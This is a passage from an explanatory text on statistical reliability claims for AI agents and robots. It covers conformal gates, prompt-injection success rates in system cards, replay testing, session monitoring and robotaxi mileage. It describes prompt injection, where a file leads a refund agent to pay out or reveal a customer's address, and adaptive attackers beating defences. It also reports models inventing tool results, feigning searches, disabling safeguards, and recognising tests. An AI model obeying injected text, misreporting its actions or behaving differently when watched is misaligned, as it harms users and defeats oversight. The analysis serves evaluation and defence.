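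Changes other than traffic can also raise the measured failure rate. Bedi and colleagues calibrated a gate that selected sentences by importance, then added a second filter without recalibrating. The average share of missed omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset. A change of scorer can matter as much. In a sample of 15 doctor-patient conversations, the omission gate missed 3.3% of omissions according to the AI model that had labelled the calibration documents, 6.7% according to one clinician, and 21.0% according to another. The sample is tiny, but the documents and the gate were the same each time, and only the definition of a failure changed.

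*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for simulated robots that pick up and move objects. The robot generates several possible actions and chooses the best one, and the gate decides whether to carry it out. An action is unsafe if, for example, the robot presses much harder than a human expert would. Without the gate, 8.6% of actions were unsafe. The target was at most 5% of the actions carried out.

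| Test condition | Median unsafe rate | Splits that met the 5% target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Different sampling temperature | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects not used in calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More random noise in the actions | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues count the bound as holding in the first four rows, where the median is below 5%. But even with no shift, one in seven random splits of the data missed the target. Some of those misses may be due to chance, since each split has a limited number of test actions, and conformal risk control guarantees the target only on average. The method is also inconsistent, because its theorem limits unsafe actions as a share of those carried out, while its threshold formula limits them as a share of all decisions. At 78% coverage, the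 formula allows 6.4% of the actions carried out to be unsafe, as calculated earlier.

The bound failed when noise rose slightly above the calibrated range of 0.02 to 0.20. The median unsafe rate was 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 (the figure in the table), and 11.2% at 0.30. Coverage at 0.25 was higher than under normal conditions, so the gate was approving more actions as they became more dangerous. An operator who monitored only how often the robot declined to act would have thought the system was working well.

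## Prompt-injection figures in developers' reports: when someone chooses the inputs

In a prompt injection attack, text in a web page, email or file makes an agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. For example, a file attached to a refund request might contain text that gets the shop's agent to pay out or reveal another customer's address.

Unlike ordinary changes in traffic, an attacker is trying to make the agent fail, and can study the agent and try again. Developers now publish attack success rates in their system cards, the test reports that accompany a model's release. An attack success rate is the failure rate for runs that contain an attack. It can vary widely between tests of the same model. One card reports a rate of 0.4% for Claude Opus 5 in one test and 90.9% in another.

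### What the percentages count

That card is Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. One of its tests uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which the security company Gray Swan collected from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. The first figure comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.15%, but they include about four runs of each attack, so the true bound is higher.

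The other test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns which attacks work. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 in total. Gray Swan ran two versions, an older one and a stronger one. The table shows the results with extended thinking on and without the extra safeguards described below.

| Model | Older attacker, successful attempts | Older attacker, scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker, successful attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios with a success |
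|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The older attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, and at least once in 67.5% of scenarios. The first figure is more useful to someone who expects a single attack, and the second to someone who expects a persistent attacker. A defence can also change the two figures by different amounts. Anthropic's probes, which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36.

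The Shade tables have no confidence intervals, although the same card gives margins of error for many of its other safety tests. A result of 31 out of 40 scenarios has a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 89%. Some differences in the tables are probably noise. For example, the older attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 without thinking was 0.15% without probes and 0.20% with them, a difference of about four attempts in 8,000.

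OpenAI also uses an automated attacker, called GPT-Red. OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive through tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

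Turning a rate of 2.87% into a bound requires the number of attempts. Five successes in 174 attempts would give that rate with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 6.6%, while 287 in 10,000 would narrow it to 2.6% to 3.2%.

Gray Swan (2026), an outside tester, launched a self-funded public collection of 17 safety benchmarks on 1 December. Its prompt-injection test gave attack success rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. The highest rate was 94.3%, for an Nvidia model. PromptArmor advertises its rival benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with any successful attack on Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts that claim and shows that a rate of zero on other benchmarks established little.

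Even when a report gives all the raw counts, the success rate depends on what goes into the numerator and the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate was 12.8% among the attacks that participants chose to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response.

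In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For a claim that an agent takes no harmful action, the relevant failure rate would be about 16%.

The competition paper does give intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that call tools. Getting an interval that narrow requires treating roughly 90,000 attempts as independent, but many weren't. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

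### From one attempt to a hundred

As with harmful outputs, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. At p = 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred such attempts succeeds is 63%. The table compares this formula with published results, including two older ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the model's November 2025 release, and VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface.

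| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Sonnet 5, older Shade attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% | 45.2% |
| Fable 5, fixed attack set | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
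| Fable 5.1, fixed attack set | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 reached 63% after a hundred attempts, which is what the formula gives for a 1% rate per attempt, but the measured rate for one attempt was nearly 5%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred, almost the same as the published figures. Another hundred attempts would then barely raise the rate.

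Differences between tasks also kept pass@3 on ShellBench below this formula's figure. Repeating similar attacks has the same effect, because they tend to fail together. Fable 5.1's results match the formula, but five successes are too few to show whether successes cluster.

The flattening is reassuring only if the agent works in the resistant scenarios. An attacker who can choose the scenario will choose one of the others, where a 7.5% success rate means it takes about 13 attempts on average to succeed.

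The number of scenarios also affects how precise these figures are. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 fell to 57.1% with safeguards, which would match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If there were only 14, the 95% interval for the 78.6% figure runs from 49% to 95%.

Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in the competition rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of flattening. They counted every success, including repeats in the same scenario, so this is consistent with the table. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

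### Why the rate depends on the attacker

Suppose an agent would obey one of 10,000 possible injected texts. A tester who picks texts at random will see a failure in about 0.01% of runs, and has a 97% chance of completing 299 runs without one. An attacker who has found the text that works can send it in every run, and the same agent will then fail 100% of the time.

Ordinary users' inputs have a deployment distribution, even if nobody has measured it, but the distribution of an attacker's inputs depends on what the attacker knows, how they choose each text, and how often they may try. Together, these factors define the attack procedure A, and p(A) is the agent's failure rate against it. An average-case claim is that p(A) ≤ δ for one stated procedure, while a worst-case claim is that p(A) ≤ δ for every procedure within some budget.

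Testing with one attack procedure can refute a worst-case claim, because the maximum success rate across all procedures is at least as high as the rate for that one. It can't prove the claim, however many attempts fail, because an untested procedure may succeed more often.

When Gray Swan replaced the older Shade attacker with a stronger one, the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, with the same scenarios and the same number of attempts. A bound on the success rate based on the older attacker's 8,000 attempts would have been precise, but far too low for the new attacker.

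Opus 4.5 has three published success rates for a single prompt-injection attempt: 0.5% in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 2.5% when they reran 2,679 successful attacks from it, and 4.7% in the model's release figures. Dziemian and colleagues call their competition rates an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the other two rates are higher, so 0.5% wasn't an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

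Results from a fixed set of attacks also depend on which models the attacks were developed against. In the reruns, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. A large collection of attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safe. Anthropic also notes that models do worse on attacks from competitions they took part in, because people tailored attacks to them. It excludes such models from its comparison, which is fairer but also means that the 0.1% for Fable 5.1 comes from attacks that nobody had developed against it.

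A large number of attacks also doesn't guarantee variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection and then tried new attacks in 40 difficult cases. The model trained on the larger collection failed in up to 19 cases and the other in up to 11. With only 40 cases, chance could explain the gap, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few ideas, so the effective sample size was much smaller than the number of attacks.

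The same team trained models with a more varied collection. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases. SecurityBrief reports that Google found the same weakness in simpler defences, which worked against fixed attacks but less well against adaptive ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues for testing with the strongest attacks available, since weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

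Even Shade does not adapt fully to the model under test, because Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against new ones. This matters for Fable 5.1 because its safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger attacker's test, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself.

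Those 2,826 runs aren't a random sample, because the classifiers decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered. Shade had also practised on older models. For both reasons, the runs don't support the 0.11% bound that the zero-failure rule would give. The rate for the combined system, which is what users get, was 56.87%. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2, released in November, also falls back to Opus 4.8 at times.

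### Certifying safety, or costing an attack

Many security specialists would not accept any of these percentages as proof that an agent is safe, because an attacker needs only one success and can then reuse it. In the competition reruns, successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. Anthropic points out that one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes. If 1% of such emails work, and each works on either every agent or none, one email in 100 compromises all thousand users and the rest compromise nobody.

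A failure rate averaged over ordinary traffic hides the risk from an attacker, who controls both the share of inputs that are attacks and how often they succeed. Suppose one in 1,000 of the refund agent's tickets contains an attack, and 3% of the attacks succeed. The successful attacks add only 0.003 percentage points to the failure rate, which hardly affects a claim with δ = 1%. If someone then finds an attack that works half the time and sends it until it makes up half of all tickets, the failure rate rises to at least 25%.

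Security engineers therefore prefer limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own documentation says model behaviour is not a security control, and advises customers to restrict network access to the destinations an agent needs. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the system around the model, and warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real deployments.

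The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample from a larger source, we can be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed in at most 2.3% of that source's scenarios. Two months later, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 18% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding with probes on. Browsing and coding are different settings, but the headline's "solved" was premature for agents in general.

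The case for publishing the percentages is that they help people compare defences and estimate what an attack would cost. SecurityWeek describes the realistic aim of security as making attacks harder and more expensive. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed once, so cutting p from 1% to 0.1% raises the average from 100 to 1,000.

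Detection makes this reduction more valuable. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked afterwards. The chance of succeeding before then is

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.05)],

or about 17% at p = 1% and 2% at p = 0.1%. The same arithmetic can show when an improvement is too small to matter. In one of Google's email tests, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. An attacker who could repeat the whole procedure independently would need 1.9 tries on average instead of one.

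This argument is sound as long as the attacker stays the same, but a different attacker can change even the rankings. The older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A buyer who chose between them on the older figures would have picked the system that did worse against the stronger attacker.

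### A claim that names its attacker

A defensible claim specifies the attacker, the number of attempts, the defences in place and the date, as well as everything an ordinary reliability claim needs. For the refund agent, it might read: "In December 2026, with injection probes on and software enforcing refund limits, version 3 keeps other customers' data private in at least 95% of scenarios from a stated source when a named automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each."

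Each scenario counts as one trial, which fails if any attempt succeeds. With 200 attempts per scenario, showing with 95% confidence that the agent resists the attacker in at least 95% of scenarios takes 59 scenarios without a successful attempt, or 11,800 attempts. Showing the same for 99% of scenarios takes 299, or 59,800 attempts. The attacker must also start afresh in each scenario, because the results are no longer independent if it carries over what it learned from earlier ones.

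The date of a figure matters because collections of attacks grow. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) quoted a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Anthropic's September card, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. The September test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and ran with the fallback to older models switched on.

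## Tests built from real user sessions: bringing the test closer to use

Most of an agent's traffic comes from ordinary users, and a developer who keeps logs can build tests from their requests. This should narrow the gap between the test and deployment distributions. One project from 2026 rebuilt old sessions as benchmark tasks. Another replayed old conversations with a new model to predict how it would behave after release.

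### From 110,170 sessions to 281 tasks

The 281 tasks in *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) come from 110,170 logged sessions of OpenClaw, a popular harness for agents that edit files and run commands. The users were employees of a single organisation doing their normal work.

| Stage | Number left | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 110,170 | |
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Plain chat |
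| Cleaned | 40,713 | Scheduled jobs, templates and other text that no user wrote |
| High quality | 6,995 | Very short or unclear requests, secrets, duplicates, follow-ups |
| Scorable | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions without a checkable result |
| Candidates | 414 | Sessions not selected or not rebuilt |
| Final tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or unreproducible tasks |

To turn a session into a task, the team rebuilt the files and software the agent had to work with. They rewrote the request so that it made sense without the earlier conversation and removed private details. They wrote a program that checks the final files and output, for example by confirming that a file exists and has the right contents. Trial runs with agents helped them find faulty tasks, which they repaired or rejected.

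Fourteen models attempted each task three times. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 65.8% of runs and solved 75.1% of tasks at least once.

### Where the random sample ends

The first two cuts mostly narrow the claim to tool-using sessions with a real user. The quality filter then removed 83% of the cleaned sessions, so the remaining tasks are no longer a random sample of those users' requests. An unclear request or a follow-up such as "now do the same for the other one" is probably harder for an agent than a complete instruction. Removing duplicates also means that a request people make every day counts no more than one they made once.

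The next filter dropped failed sessions that left nothing to check, so the selection of tasks depends partly on how well the original agent did. If today's agents struggle with the same requests, the benchmark will overstate their success rate. Tasks that needed private services, passwords or a graphical interface were also more likely to drop out. Nearly every task a refund agent handles needs a private service, the payment system.

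Lv and colleagues write that they drew candidates from the cleaned sessions, but their stage counts indicate that they first filtered for scorable sessions. The order matters little because every released task had to pass all the filters. They also guaranteed rare categories a minimum number of tasks. Reweighting can correct for that minimum, but it can't make up for leaving out requests that had no chance of selection.

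To check the result, the team compared the final tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions on four features: task type, number of user messages, number of tools available and number of tool calls. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1 bit, was below 0.05 on all four. The figure for task type, 0.0294 bits, is still compatible with a total variation distance of up to 0.20. None of the four features measures how hard a task is, so a filter could remove most of the difficult requests and leave all four distributions almost unchanged.

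In a separate comparison that sorts several benchmarks into shared categories, RealClawBench is the closest to this organisation's traffic, with a total variation distance of 0.271, compared with 0.538 for Claw-Eval and 0.804 for the coding benchmark SWE-bench. But by the inequality for shifts in traffic, a distance of 0.271 could still raise a failure rate of 34.2% to as much as 61.3%, even if the tasks within each category were perfectly representative.

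The team repeated the procedure on later sessions, which yielded 34 new tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% of runs on these and Opus 4.7 passed 61.8%, whereas Opus had been slightly ahead on the original set. With 34 tasks, the margin of error is around 15 points either way, so the reversal may be due to chance. Rebuilding tasks is slow and selective, and even a perfect score on all 281 tasks would only support an upper bound of 1.06% on the failure rate.

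### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's approach needs much less selection. The company described an early version in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations", and the fullest account comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
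2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use an AI grader to label the response for each kind of misbehavior. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, users who had opted out of having their conversations used this way, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

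The team forecast the rates of 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4. They registered their first forecasts before the model's release, then improved the method and registered new ones after it, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviors, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
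| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.)

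Replay predicted nearly the whole increase when the rate of invented tool results more than tripled, but the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Replay is best at predicting large changes. When a rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between successive models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was correct in 7. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor gave forecasts about as good as replay's overall, and better for 9 of the 20 behaviors.

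A reliability claim needs an upper bound, and these forecasts don't provide one. The real rate was above the forecast for 12 of the 20 behaviors. Multiplying every forecast by four would have bounded the real rate for every behavior except calculator hacking, but nobody could have known the right factor in advance.

Suppose the requirement is that a response shows none of the 20 behaviors. The forecast rates add up to 1.22% and the real rates to 1.44%. Some responses probably had several labels, so the actual failure rate could be between 0.32%, the rate of the most common behavior, and 1.44%. Even after release, then, the published figures don't show whether GPT-5.4 met δ = 1% per response.

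Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Even when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates differed from those in live use. If the replay had matched the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the error. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published before the full study, warned of significant biases in some estimates.

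Replay can also reveal failures that nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed responses would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. If the search detects any kind that occurs at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The study tested that sensitivity on only one behavior, which was fairly common.

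### Why agents are harder to replay

Testers can replay a chat response from text alone, but an agent's actions change its environment. Suppose version 3 of the refund agent paid a customer immediately, and version 4 asks for a photo first. The log contains no photo or reply from the customer, so testers have to stop the replay there or make up what happens next. Connecting version 4 to the real payment system would cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

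OpenAI solves this by having a second language model invent the tools' responses. For coding tasks, this simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. Williams and colleagues gave a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all these aids, where guessing would give 50%. But a simulation that looks realistic to a model can still be wrong about whether a command would have deleted a file.

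The method also replays only one turn. The old model produced the earlier part of the conversation, so the test misses any mistake that the new model would have made at the start and then built on. The forecasts are rates per turn, and a rate of 0.06% per turn allows failures in up to 1.2% of twenty-turn sessions. The researchers found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary.

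Users also adapt to the agent. Once it handles small refunds well, the shop may let it negotiate with suppliers, and customers who discover that it accepts a certain excuse will use that excuse more often. Last month's conversations don't include these changes. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, which is when a developer would most want a forecast.

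### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Replay should reduce this problem because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether each of many records came from a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests.

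The results for agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. The reasoning of GPT-6 Astra showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. (Several models produced the original sessions, so that last comparison is rough.)

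In the same replay, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's responses, such as disabling a safeguard or using a password without permission. If the tasks were independent and the monitor made no errors, 34 in 54,218 would give a 95% upper bound of 0.08% on the failure rate. But a cautious tester could treat the 9.6% as untested, since Astra might have acted differently if it had thought the task was real. If Astra failed on all of those tasks in real use, the failure rate would be close to 10%.

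The true effect is almost certainly much smaller, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks on which either model showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra is better behaved than Sol, but weaker evidence for the 0.08% figure, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

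### Do future users have a distribution?

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a more basic objection to claims of this kind. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs doesn't show that future inputs will follow it. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier responses, and the product's design. Past conversations alone can't reveal the process that will produce the next ones. They argue that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee without a good reason to connect past conversations to future ones.

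One reply comes from survey sampling. Suppose the shop's agent completes 20,000 sessions in December, and reviewers find no failures in a random sample of 299. By the zero-failure rule, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of December's sessions failed.

This conclusion holds however the customers behaved, even if they copied one another, adapted to the agent or attacked it, because the only randomness in the calculation comes from the shop's own draw. It does require complete logs and correct scoring. It also covers only December, and the shop can reach it only after the customers have been served.

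The objection still holds for a claim about January. Mukundan and colleagues accept that an assumed distribution may be defensible for a bounded workflow, and a refund desk is closer to that than a general assistant is. Even so, some evidence suggests that such estimates go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that.

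### Checking the bound again and again

A shop can keep sampling sessions so that its estimate doesn't go stale. But if it recalculates an ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate after every reviewed session, and announces success the first time the bound drops to 1%, a bad agent gets many chances to pass. For an agent that fails in exactly 1% of sessions, the chance of having passed grows from 5.0% after 299 sessions to 12.8% after 1,049, and slowly approaches 100% as the shop keeps checking.

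A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one after each observation, and the chance that even one of them is false is at most α. The shop can therefore look at the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which uses confidence sequences to check data labels, traces them to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins.

One way to build such a sequence resembles a series of bets. To test whether the failure rate could be 1%, start with a score of 1. After each clean session, multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, which raises it by about 0.8%. After each failure, multiply it by 0.002/0.01, which cuts it to a fifth. (The 0.002 is the failure rate that the shop hopes the agent has.) If the true rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is

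0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.002/0.01) = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the score has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is higher, the score tends to shrink. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair bets, limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to at most 1/20, or 5%. When it does reach 20, the shop can reject a failure rate of 1% or more. Running the same bet against every other possible rate, and keeping the rates that it has not rejected, gives the full confidence sequence.

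| Failures so far | Sessions needed, ordinary bound | Sessions needed, betting score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,378 |

The betting score lets testers keep checking results as sessions accumulate, but it needs 25% more sessions than the fixed 299-run test when there are no failures. In return, a failure only delays a good agent's pass. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of passing the fixed test, but with the betting score it is certain to pass eventually, after about 620 sessions on average.

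If the shop had hoped for a failure rate of zero instead of 0.2%, the score would reach 20 after 299 clean sessions, but a single failure would reduce it to zero permanently. The zero-failure rule is therefore the extreme case of this bet.

The betting score stays valid even if sessions aren't independent, as long as, under the hypothesis being tested, each session has at least a 1% chance of failing given everything that came before. If the failure rate changes over time, a passing score of 20 shows only that the rate was below 1% at some point. A shop that has already passed its agent therefore needs a separate alarm to detect a recent rise in failures.

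### What 100 reviews a week can catch

Suppose the refund agent handles 5,000 sessions a week and reviewers read 100 chosen at random. The agent normally fails in 0.5% of sessions. Then a supplier changes its order numbers, and the failure rate rises to 2%, which adds 75 failures a week.

An alarm that goes off at three or more failures in a week's sample has a 32% chance of catching this in any given week. Detection takes about three weeks on average, and by then there have been around 230 extra failures. The alarm also has a 52% chance of going off falsely at least once in a normal year. Raising the threshold to four failures lowers that chance to 8%, but increases the average delay to seven weeks and the extra failures to about 530.

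A problem confined to a small group of sessions is harder to detect. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that exceeds a minimum share of the total and has an average score below a target. If the agent fails in every session about a new product, and those sessions make up 1% of traffic, the week's 100 reviews have a 37% chance of including none of them.

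Reviewers could read the most suspicious sessions instead of a random selection, and would probably correct more errors that way. But they find errors only in the sessions they read, as in the setting of *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026). If nobody reads the sessions that look fine, the shop can't tell how often those fail.

A compromise is importance sampling, which gives every session some known chance of review and suspicious sessions a higher one. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combines such random reviews with an automatic score for every case and builds a confidence sequence from both. Sessions that looked fine carry the largest weights, so a few unexpected violations among them can change the estimate substantially.

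Random reviews are a poor way to catch rare, disastrous failures. If one session in 10,000 exposes another customer's records, the shop will have about one exposure every two weeks, and reviewers who read 2% of sessions will take nearly two years on average to see the first case. The shop would do better to search every log for other customers' details, investigate every complaint, and block the agent's access to records it doesn't need.

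## Driverless cars: a reliability claim supported by use on public roads

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far a driverless car would have to drive to show that it causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a run and a death is a failure, the zero-failure rule with α = 5% gives

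n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

At the time, the leading developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

Proving that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. A car with a death rate 20% lower would have only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so the test has to allow for some deaths. By the normal approximation, the upper bound on its death rate falls below the human rate when

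1.645 × √(0.872 × 10⁻⁸ / n) ≤ 0.218 × 10⁻⁸,

which takes about 5 billion miles and 43 deaths. Even then, the car would pass only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes around 11 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish a car's safety before its release, much as Littlewood and Strigini had concluded for aircraft software. Since then, one company's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in passenger service.

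### What 271 million miles show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and the intervals don't include any uncertainty in the human figure.

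| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was smaller, from 169 to 88, probably because another driver usually causes them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. It found the same 96% reduction at intersections, with an interval from 87% to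 99%, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

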